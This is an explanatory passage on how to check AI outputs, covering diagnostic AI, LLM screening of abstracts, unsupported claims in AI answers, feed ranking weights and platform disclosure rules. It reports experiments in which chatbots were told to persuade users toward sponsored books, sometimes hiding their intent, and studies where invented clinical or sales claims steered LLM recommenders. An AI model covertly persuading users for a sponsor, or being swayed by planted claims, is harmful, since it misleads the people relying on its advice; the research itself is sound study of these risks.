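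People can also make mistakes by ignoring the AI. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists examine 115 biopsy slides from the larynx with and without AI. They found 88.8% of invasive cancers with it and 82.7% without it. On five occasions, a pathologist using the AI missed a cancer that he or she had recognized without it. All the misses in which the AI was also wrong came from six slides that it had labelled low-confidence, and less experienced pathologists followed it anyway. But on 15 occasions, the AI correctly reported a cancer and the pathologist rated it as only precancerous. In this study, telling pathologists to be more sceptical of the AI might have made them miss more cancers than it helped them find.

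### When the program learns the wrong thing

A classifier can do well in a test without having learned to recognize the disease, by relying on some other feature that happened to go with the right answer in its training data. This is called *shortcut learning*. John Zech and colleagues described a well-known case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained classifiers on chest X-rays from different hospitals, one of which had a much higher rate of pneumonia than another. The X-rays also differed in ways unrelated to the lungs, such as the metal markers staff place beside the patient to show left and right. The researchers found that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, and that classifiers often did worse on X-rays from hospitals they hadn't trained on.

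A program can find most pneumonia cases just by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose 340 of 1,000 X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia, but only 10 of 1,000 from hospital B. A program that flags every image with hospital A's marker will find 340 of the 350 cases, a sensitivity of 97%, without using any information about the lungs. Its specificity is only 60%, but if it also detects a few real signs of disease, its overall results may look good. If hospital A then uses it on its own patients, the program will flag nearly all of them.

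Testing the program on more images from both hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the shortcut would work on those too. The hospitals could calculate the results for each site separately, try the program at a third hospital, or cover the markers and see whether its answers change. (A heatmap might also show that it was looking at the marker, if the heatmap is accurate.)

A related problem arises when developers train a program to predict something other than what its users care about. Sánchez describes an American program meant to identify patients who needed extra care, which used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program overlooked many Black patients who needed care. Testing how well it predicted spending would not have revealed this. When researchers simulated selecting patients by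 a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected for help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Screening research abstracts

AI can also scan text. In a *systematic review*, researchers try to find every study on a question, which can mean reading thousands of abstracts to pick out a few dozen relevant papers. A language model can read the abstracts first and flag the ones that people should read.

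Cao, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Prompt Templates for Large Language Model–Driven Screening in Systematic Reviews*, tested GPT-4's screening on ten published reviews. With carefully written instructions, its overall sensitivity was 97.7% and its specificity 85.2%. But sensitivity ranged from 86.7% to 100% between reviews, and newer models may do better or worse on any particular review.

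Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. At the overall rates, the model would keep 98 relevant abstracts and 725 irrelevant ones. That means 12% of its flags would be right, half the rate in the mammogram example, but the false alarms would matter much less because each takes someone a minute to reject. People would read 823 abstracts instead of 5,000. The more serious error is missing a study that would have changed the review's conclusion. The model would miss about 2 relevant studies at the overall sensitivity and 13 at the lowest.

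Missed studies are even harder to discover than missed cancers, because an overlooked paper never causes symptoms. Even if a random sample of 300 rejected abstracts contains no relevant papers, the model could still have missed about 42, and its sensitivity could be as low as 70%. Seeding the set with known relevant papers works better, and researchers usually know some before they start. If they know 30 such papers and the model keeps them all, its sensitivity on papers like these is probably above 90%. Famous papers may be easier to recognize, however, so the researchers should also look through the reference lists of the studies they include. If those lists lead to 40 relevant papers that were among the 5,000, and the model kept only 34 of them, the researchers have good reason to read more of what it rejected.

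### A procedure for the clinic

Before using the program, the clinic should test it on known cases from its own machines, including interval cancers as well as those found at screening. It should also run the program on ordinary mammograms from women who stayed healthy, to find out how many false alarms to expect.

In daily use, the radiologist should make her own decision and record it before she sees what the program flagged. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) tried this order in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. Ten trainees rated mammograms alone and then, four weeks later, reviewed their ratings with the AI's output, changing 9.7% of them. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious enough for a biopsy, the trainees identified 72.0% at first and 82.3% after the review. Some of the improvement may have come from looking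 twice, since no group reviewed its ratings without AI. The study also used the experts' opinion as its standard rather than biopsy results. But the first ratings recorded what the trainees thought before the program could influence them.

If the radiologist changes her mind, she should write down why. Sánchez cites Sokol's recommendation that doctors be able to give a reason for following or rejecting a program's advice other than the fact that the program gave it. For example, she could write "There is a small mass I overlooked," which a colleague can check.

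MASAI did not fully follow this order. Its radiologists saw the risk score from the start and turned on the marks only at the end. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, so that they would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms about low-risk ones. The trial didn't compare this with hiding the score, so nobody knows which works better. A clinic could use the score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram and still hide it from the first one.

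The clinic should also sample the unflagged mammograms, taking extra ones from just below the cut-off to find more missed cancers for the same amount of reading. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,803 unflagged women have scores in that range, including 9 of the 12 whose cancers were missed. A sample of 300 from this group would include 2 or 3 of the cancers on average, while a sample of 300 from all the unflagged women would usually include none. To estimate the total number missed, the clinic also needs to sample the other 8,803 women and scale each sample's count up to the size of its group. A second radiologist should read these images without knowing the program's result. She will find only visible cancers, so the clinic still has to follow up everyone through the cancer registry.

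Finally, the clinic has to track false alarms and missed cancers together, because it can always reduce one by allowing more of the other. Suppose it raises the cut-off so that the scan flags 100 women instead of 197, and 40 of them have cancer. The positive predictive value rises from 24% to 40%, and 89 fewer healthy women get a worrying phone call, but missed cancers rise from 12 to 20. The clinic will see the improvement within weeks, while many of the extra missed cancers may not be found for up to two years.

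## Checking a summary: unsupported claims, omissions and citations

The councillor could check her summary against the engineering report this week and find every mismatch, whereas a clinic has to wait for missed cancers to come to light. But she doesn't have time to read the whole report, so she needs to know which errors to expect, how common they are and where to look first.

### Five kinds of error

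These invented examples show how a summary of the flood report could go wrong:

| Error | In the report | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Nothing about grants | The government will pay half the cost |
| Changed name or number | The wall has to be 3.8 metres high | The wall has to be 4.8 metres high |
| Overstated conclusion | The wall would probably have held back the last flood | The wall will end flooding in the town |
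| Wrong attribution | A residents' group prefers the wall to the other options | The engineers prefer the wall to the other options |
| Omission | The wall would send more water towards 40 houses downstream | Nothing about those houses |

The councillor can check for the first four errors by comparing sentences in the summary with the report. Changed numbers are the easiest to catch. She could miss an overstated conclusion even with the right page open, because the two versions are about the same thing and differ mainly in certainty.

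When the summary omits something, she has no sentence to look up. A summary that doesn't mention the 40 houses reads as smoothly as a summary of a report on a town with no houses downstream. A one-page summary can't include everything in a 90-page report. Leaving out the type of concrete is fine for a councillor but could be a serious mistake for a builder, so what counts as an omission depends on the reader as well as the source.

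### Unsupported claims and false claims

An *unsupported claim* is a statement in a summary that the source or cited page does not back up, whether or not it is true. Suppose the engineers never define "hundred-year flood", and the chatbot adds that such a flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. This claim is unsupported, but true and helpful.

A claim can also be false even when its source supports it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were usually right, but TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes some of their mistakes. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, although the government had replaced that rate with £9.95 in June 2025. A web page from before the change would fully support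 the wrong figure.

Other errors come from combining correct facts incorrectly. When Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini once answered 12,210. It had subtracted July's arrivals from a total that ran to 1 August, so its answer wrongly included arrivals on 1 August. Someone who looked up the two original numbers would have found both correct.

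Whether support or truth matters more depends on what the councillor wants to know. If she plans to tell the meeting what the engineers concluded, every unsupported claim attributed to them is an error, even if it is true. If she wants to know how likely the town is to flood, she needs to know whether the claims are true, and the engineers themselves may be wrong. She can usually check in a few minutes whether the report supports a claim, but checking whether the claim is true may require another engineer.

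### How often Google's AI Overviews go beyond their sources

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written answers that appear above the ordinary search results and link to web pages. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending American searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them.

The researchers saved each overview and the text of the pages it cited, except those on social media and video platforms. They then had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into about 13 single factual claims each. The model compared every claim with the full text of all the pages its overview cited.

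| Result | Share of 98,020 claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The cited pages support it | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |

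The last three rows come to 11.0% before rounding, so about one claim in nine was unsupported. Some of these claims may have had support on the social media pages that the researchers didn't read. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure. Google probably took many temperatures from a live feed, and the cited page showed different ones by the time the researchers saved it.

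The 11% rate may not hold for the councillor's summary. Half of the searches were about sport, and a typical overview drew on eight short web pages, while her chatbot worked from one long technical report. The rate is still a reasonable figure to plan with until her council has tested its own chatbot on enough reports.

### What the rate means for one summary

Suppose her summary contains 20 claims, each with an 11% chance of being unsupported. She should expect about two to be unsupported. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%.

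In practice, errors cluster in particular overviews. Xu and colleagues found no unsupported claims in 41.9% of overviews. If errors were independent, an overview of average length would have about a 22% chance of containing none, though differences in length account for some of the gap. The 10,816 unsupported claims were in 4,350 overviews, an average of about 2.5 each. The chance that the councillor's summary contains at least one is therefore probably below 90%, but if she finds one, she has more reason to expect others.

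A quick spot check would often miss unsupported claims. If 2 of a summary's 20 claims are unsupported and a reader checks 5 at random, she will miss both 55% of the time. Checking 10 lowers this to 24%, and she would have to check 14 to get it below 10%.

She will do better to choose which claims to check by how much time she would lose if they were wrong. The rule from the clerk's test was to check when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. If a check takes 5 minutes (*c*) and catches 80% of errors (*d*), and *p* is 11%, she should look up any claim that would lose her more than 5 ÷ (0.11 × 0.8), or about 57 minutes, if it were unsupported. If she minds only claims that the source contradicts, *p* is 2.7% and the threshold rises to nearly four hours.

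### Errors in answers about news and elections

Counting errors per answer gives much higher figures than counting them per claim. In the same data from Xu and colleagues, 11% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC counted how many AI answers to news questions had significant problems. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news, and their journalists evaluated over 3,000 answers. The main results in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) come from 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of these answers. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31%, with accuracy in 20% and with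 missing context in 14%.

Gemini raised the average considerably because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 24% or less for the others. When Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as fact. It also altered a quotation from the sketch and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this.

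An answer without any sources could count as having a significant issue, so the 45% doesn't mean that nearly half the answers were false. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they weren't neutral. The results for individual questions may be more useful to a reader, since figures that change quickly need more checking than settled facts. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of a recent earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

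The companies have since replaced the assistants tested in this study. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish repetition of the study, presented in January 2026, that had similar results. The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

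NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports more recent figures for election questions, from an ongoing study of seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. The questions and the definition of an error differed from the EBU's, so these figures don't show that errors fell from 45% to 11%.

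In the election study, accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. When asked how to vote in a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may not have been active because the researchers used a programming interface for part of the study. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

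### Correct answers with links that don't support them

An AI system can become more accurate while its links become less useful for checking it. Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times* using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI. It ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

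Of the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess in the second round, 630 were correct and fully supported. Another 842 gave the correct answer but included at least one unsupported claim. Oumi checked only the answer for truth but checked every claim for support, so in many of the 842, the unsupported claims may be side remarks rather than the answer itself.

In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes". The spokesperson said that it used "one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" known for its errors, and that the questions were unlike real searches. The objection to the questions has some force against the 91% figure. The Decoder notes that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed, so ordinary searches may well be easier. The objection has less force against the comparison between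 the two rounds, because both used the same questions. Oumi also says that Gemini models' scores on the benchmark are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made.

The objection to AI grading is harder to dismiss, because Oumi reports checking its program's grades by hand on only a small sample, including 25 accurate overviews. Longer overviews could also explain part of the change. If 95% of claims have support, 60% of ten-claim overviews will be fully supported, but only 36% of twenty-claim ones. If Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews than Gemini 2, the share that were fully supported would have fallen even if each claim was just as likely to have support.

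In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,610 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimated that the pages cited in Google's overviews supported about 57% of the statements the researchers could check. One overview told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages advised this.

The questions came with doctors' lists of points that a good answer should include or avoid. Agnoli and colleagues had a language model score the overviews against these lists. An overview's score was unrelated to the share of its statements that had support, and overviews with no citations at all did about as well as the others. The researchers suggest three possible reasons. The cited pages may be out of date, the model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or it may write the answer first and look for matching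 links afterwards. In the last two cases, a link wouldn't show where the claim came from.

Studies of AI Overviews have reached very different support rates, partly because they compared the claims with different things:

| Study | Questions | What the checker compared each claim with | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | The full text of every page the overview cited | 89% |
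| Oumi, second round | Difficult factual questions | The passages that the links pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, many of them long | The pages cited for that statement | 57% |

The subject alone can't explain the differences, because Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims in their health overviews. The two stricter comparisons are more realistic for someone who clicks on a link to check a sentence, since she is unlikely to read the other seven pages as well. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Google users clicked on a link in the AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

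### Measuring what a summary leaves out

The doctors' lists also show what the overviews left out. Of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors. This is partly because the lists were meant for slightly longer answers. The stated errors could still be serious. Where doctors had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, 22% of the overviews made at least one.

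The council's clerk could test for omissions in the same way. She would ask an engineer to read a report and list the ten points a councillor most needs to know. The engineer would do this before either of them sees the summary, because the topics in a well-written summary can seem like the natural ones to include. She would then count how many of the ten points the chatbot included. If it included 80 of 100 such points across ten reports, a councillor could expect to miss about two important points per report, even if every sentence she read was correct.

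### Human and automated checkers

Reading a summary through and asking whether it seems right is a poor way to find errors, because readers can mistake fluency for accuracy. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Annotators who didn't know who had written each summary rated it from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and for faithfulness to the source, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones for coherence.

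Liu and colleagues think this explains why some earlier studies favoured the models. In those studies, people were only asked which summary they preferred, and an overall preference mixes how well a summary reads with how much it contains. In Liu and colleagues' own study, annotators also ranked the human summaries higher overall, in 66% to 90% of comparisons, perhaps because rating each quality separately made them pay more attention to content. The human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew when the researchers used newly written summaries that the models couldn't have seen in training.

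Software can check claims one by one without tiring. An automated claim checker scans a summary for unsupported claims and flags them, so like other scans it has a sensitivity and a specificity. Agnoli and colleagues tested HallOumi, a public checker made by Oumi, against people's judgements of 100 statements. (Oumi used a newer version in its own test.) HallOumi flagged 30 of the 33 statements that people considered unsupported, a sensitivity of 91%. It also flagged 16 of the 67 that people considered supported, so its specificity was 76%.

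At the 11% rate, 1,000 claims would include 110 unsupported ones. The checker would flag 100 of them, along with 213 supported claims, so only about a third of its flags would be right. It would still be useful as a first step, because a person could look up 313 claims instead of 1,000, and only 1.5% of the unflagged claims would be unsupported. These rates are rough, since they come from only 100 statements.

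Researchers can use the same rates to correct a checker's results. HallOumi judged 47% of the cited health statements to be supported. It should approve 76% of the statements that are supported and, by mistake, 9% of the rest, so if *s* is the true share of supported statements, 0.76*s* + 0.09(1 − *s*) = 0.47. This gives *s* = 0.57, the estimate Agnoli and colleagues report, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 69%. Google's complaint about one AI grading another is therefore a good reason to measure the grader's error rate, but not to ignore its results.

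Xu and colleagues' checker agreed with people on 98 of 100 claims. But in the earlier step, when the model split overviews into claims, it missed about one fact in six, and nobody checked those facts.

Checkers that compare claims only with the source also penalize true additions. One of Liu and colleagues' five collections contains news-style summaries of scientific papers. When the checker used only the paper, summaries written by people scored worse than the average model's. Their scores recovered when the checker could consult outside knowledge, because the writers had added correct background information.

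Neither kind of checker would detect that the summary leaves out the houses downstream, because both check only the claims in the summary. A program could instead list the report's main points and look for them in the summary, but then the councillor would be relying on the program to select the points that are important to her.

### Checking the flood summary

Before she reads the summary, the councillor should write down what would decide her vote, such as the cost, who pays, who would be safer, who would be worse off and how sure the engineers are. Then she reads the summary and marks the claims that bear on these questions. She can leave the history of the river unchecked, since a mistake there wouldn't change her vote.

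Next, she looks up each of the six claims in the report. She can ask the chatbot for page numbers, but she has to go to the page herself and read the whole paragraph containing the relevant sentence. She checks that the summary and the report give the same number and unit, include the same qualifiers, such as "probably" or "if", and attribute the opinion to the same person. If she can't find a claim, she shouldn't repeat it as the engineers' view. If one of the six is wrong, she should check more of the summary, because errors tend to occur together.

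Finally, she looks for what the summary left out. For every question on her list, especially those the summary didn't answer, she checks the table of contents and the engineers' own conclusions, and searches the report for words such as "downstream", "risk", "assume" and "however". At 5 minutes per claim and half an hour for the search, the check takes about an hour, compared with three hours to read 90 pages at 2 minutes each. She could still miss a problem that the engineers described in words she didn't think of, so she should also ask one of them what a councillor ought to know before voting.

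## Checking a recommendation: whose interests it serves and what was not shown

The councillor could settle most doubts about her summary by opening the engineering report. The man who wants to learn statistics has no such document to check, because the right book depends on the reader. This makes it hard for anyone to judge whether the chatbot's suggestion to him is right, and harder still to judge thousands of suggestions to different people.

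Companies that run recommendation systems tend to measure what they can count, such as clicks and purchases. Suppose a bookshop's website shows two books to 100 people each. Twenty people click on the one with the catchier title, but only 4 of them are later glad they read it. Ten click on the other, and 9 are glad. A system trained to get clicks will put the first book on top, because judged by clicks it looks twice as good. The company may also care about things other than what suits the reader, such as its profit on each book.

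### How weights set the order

A social media feed often uses a model to predict how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post, such as liking it or replying to it. The feed multiplies each probability by a weight that the company chooses, then adds the results to get the post's score.

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its recommendation code in 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited a later version, cite an analysis of the 2023 release by Messing. He reported weights under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Here is how that weight would affect two invented posts, compared with a weight of 5:

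| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 27 times | Score if a reply counts 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's photo of the river | 30% | 0.5% | 0.30 + 0.135 = 0.435 | 0.30 + 0.025 = 0.325 |
| An angry post about the flood wall | 5% | 3% | 0.05 + 0.81 = 0.86 | 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 |

The angry post ranks first if a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, but the photo ranks first if a reply counts only 5 times as much. The order changes at a weight of 10. The predictions are the same in both cases, so evidence that they are accurate doesn't show that the weights suit the people who use the system. It could predict every like and reply perfectly and still put the wrong post first for this user.

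A shop can build its own interests into a ranking. Suppose it ranks textbooks by the chance of a sale multiplied by the profit. A textbook with a 5% chance of selling and a $12 profit scores 0.60, while one with a 10% chance and a $3 profit scores 0.30. The shop will list the first book above the second, although customers are twice as likely to buy the second.

### Stated interests, recommendations and clicks

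People often treat clicks as evidence of what users want and of how well recommendations work. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) tests both assumptions with six months of records from a mobile news app. The records cover the topics users said interested them, the articles the system recommended each day, and the articles users opened.

For 77% of 698 users, the topic they clicked on most was one of their stated interests. That figure overstates how well stated interests matched clicks, because it was still 62% when Park shuffled the stated interests among users. The stated interests also missed much of what people read. On average, only 23% of the topics in either a user's stated interests or their three most-clicked topics were in both.

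Of 11,440 clicks on days when the user had a recommended list, 11.3% were on articles in that list. This was slightly more than the 9.1% expected from lists of the same length drawn at random from that day's recommended articles. About two thirds of all clicks came through the app's headline sections, so a company that counted every click as a success for its recommendations would credit them with a lot of reading that started elsewhere.

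The app also looks less varied when judged by what people clicked than by what it recommended. The most common topic made up 37% of recommended articles but 69% of clicks. Part of this gap arises because people click on far fewer articles than the app recommends, and small samples tend to look less varied. After Park adjusted for this, the gap shrank, but among users with enough data to compare, clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations.

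These results come from one app, and Park does not claim the figures hold for other apps. The records don't show whether a user saw a recommended list before clicking or read the article after opening it. Still, the results are a good reason to ask what a company measured when it claims its recommendations match people's interests.

### The sponsored-book experiments

A company can also take money to promote particular products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with predictions recorded in advance, on how much this could influence people's choices. In these experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

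The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random and treated them as sponsored. Participants who chose at random would therefore pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot placed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
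| Chatbot actively persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded but hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and average accuracy was low mainly because most people noticed none. With the persuading chatbot, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but about 80% of the books those participants named were sponsored.

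With the labels and warning, the share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The labels and warning may have had a small effect, but more than half of participants still chose a sponsored book. Even with labels on screen, detection accuracy was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have thought of labelled promotion as bias.

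The researchers explicitly instructed the models to persuade, so these experiments show what a chatbot can do if a company tells it to sell, not what existing products do. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and says it generates answers independently of the advertising (Chu and Hou, 2026, *Incumbent Advantage*). The labeled advertisements appear below the answer, which is closer to placement than to persuasion, and placement had little effect in the experiments.

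It is also unclear how much the persuasion harmed anyone. After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, so people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot seemed to value their books about as much as the others. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. But the sponsored books were chosen at random from the catalogue and cost participants nothing. In a real shop, a seller may pay for promotion because its product is more expensive or would otherwise sell badly.

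### Shopping advice from real chatbots

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search recommend. They took 117 shopping questions that people had asked chatbots and put each one to all three services three times in September 2026.

When ChatGPT recommended a product or brand, it stated a preference in the first person, with phrases such as "my pick", in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called some product the "best" in 73% of its answers, while the other two did so in less than half.

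Yet ChatGPT's recommendations changed the most when the researchers repeated a question. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of products in both by the number in either. The average was 18% for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. If two answers each name five products, 18% means they share only one or two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

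An AI can change its recommendation without giving bad advice, for example when ten phones would suit someone equally well. But a person who asks once and reads "my pick" may well assume that this phone stood out from the rest. The audit did not measure whether the advice was good or whether commercial interests had influenced it.

The researchers also sent the same questions through each company's programming interface, which many testers use because it is easier to automate. ChatGPT's answers through the interface shared only 12% of their cited websites with its answers on the ordinary website. The interface may also have used a different model, so the researchers can't say what caused the difference. A shopper should check how testers reached a chatbot before relying on their results.

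### What sellers can do to a ranking

Sellers can influence a chatbot without paying its owner by changing how they describe their products. Chu and Hou tested this with three language models and lists of skincare products, each with one product from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. When the ratings, prices, reviews and ingredients were identical, the models chose the well-known brand in all 670 trials.

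Choosing the familiar brand isn't clearly a mistake, since many people would do the same if everything else were equal. The preference was also weak. In comparisons of two products, a rating about 0.075 stars higher was enough for the unknown brand to be chosen half the time.

More worryingly, the models accepted made-up evidence. With identical products, an unknown brand normally won about 4% of the time. When the researchers gave it an invented claim of clinical evidence, it won 73.3% of the time, ranging from 55% for Claude Sonnet to 99% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claims that stock was running out raised its win rate to only 11.6%. When all nine unknown brands claimed clinical evidence, the well-known brand went back to winning 94% of the time.

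Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, studied cases in which one option was better than the others. In their shopping task, one product met all of the user's requirements and each of the others missed one. When they made a worse product look popular, for example by claiming that it had sold more than 10,000 units in a month, the accuracy of four models fell by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 5.5 to 10 points when they attributed the worse product to a made-up prestigious brand.

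Such claims have less effect when one option is clearly better. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between job candidates and added an authority's endorsement to one of the weaker ones. When the best candidate met one more requirement than the others, the endorsement lowered accuracy from 85% to 73.5%. When the best candidate met two more, accuracy stayed at about 99%.

This is only partly reassuring, because missing a single requirement can make a recommendation useless. A statistics book that meets all the man's other requirements but assumes calculus may look almost as good as the best one, but he won't be able to read it.

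### What platforms have to disclose

One possible remedy is to make companies disclose how their systems rank things. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) does this for online platforms. Article 27 requires them to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommendation systems, and to let users change any options that the systems offer. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version that is not based on profiling. (These duties concern the system as a whole, unlike the rights to an explanation of a decision about one person.)

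The largest platforms also have to pay for independent audits of whether they comply. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first of these audits for YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which came out in late 2024. They found that auditors had checked the same duties in very different ways:

- YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an influence. They did not report how large it was.
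- The auditors of Facebook and Instagram checked that users could easily find the options and change them.
- TikTok's auditors wrote that they could not get enough evidence to determine whether the settings had worked properly throughout the period.

TikTok's auditors reached a negative conclusion where they admitted what they could not assess, while YouTube's auditors passed it based on claims with little supporting evidence. Audits that reward vague claims in this way give users little to rely on. But Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the audit reports, and later audits may be more thorough.

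Disclosures can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. Users may also not find the settings or know what they do. In the six apps that Guo and Wei examined, reaching a settings page typically took four steps, and only 9% of the notices they collected explained how widely or how long a choice would apply.

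### What X's published code leaves out

X went much further than the DSA requires by publishing its code. In 2023 it said that outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer checked the version X released in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started with the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code that produced it.

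They found 13 places where the trail ended because the code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. To describe how much an outsider can learn about each part, they use four levels:

1. The code shows both the rule and its numbers.
2. The code shows the rule, but X sets the numbers elsewhere.
3. The code shows only that it calls on an outside service or model, and what comes back.
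4. The code contains only a name.

Even at the second level, an outsider may be unable to predict a ranking. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can replace that number when the system runs. Suppose a post from a followed account scores 0.50, and a post from an account the user doesn't follow scores 0.60 before this adjustment. At 0.75, the second post drops to 0.45 and ranks below the first, but at 0.9 it would score 0.54 and rank above it.

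The parts that matter most to users, those that filter and rank posts, are even harder to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer place them in the third and fourth levels. X now also uses its language model, Grok, to moderate, label and rank posts, and has not published the model's instructions or weights. The release includes old code that the system no longer runs, so a reader could easily study a rule that has no effect. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X uses the published code.

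Publishing the code still helped, since without it nobody could have listed the 13 missing parts. But a user can't tell from the published code why one post appeared above another.

Chatbot companies are only beginning to face similar duties. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI therefore has to assess risks to consumers, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. These requirements may eventually produce better evidence about ChatGPT's shopping advice, but for now the man with the statistics book has to do most of the checking himself.

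### State the criteria and ask for a table

Like the councillor with her list of questions, the man should write down what he needs before he sees any recommendations. He might want a book that assumes no calculus, has exercises with answers and costs less than $50. He should also mark which criteria are essential, so that a claim about high sales doesn't lead him to choose a book with a chapter he can't follow.

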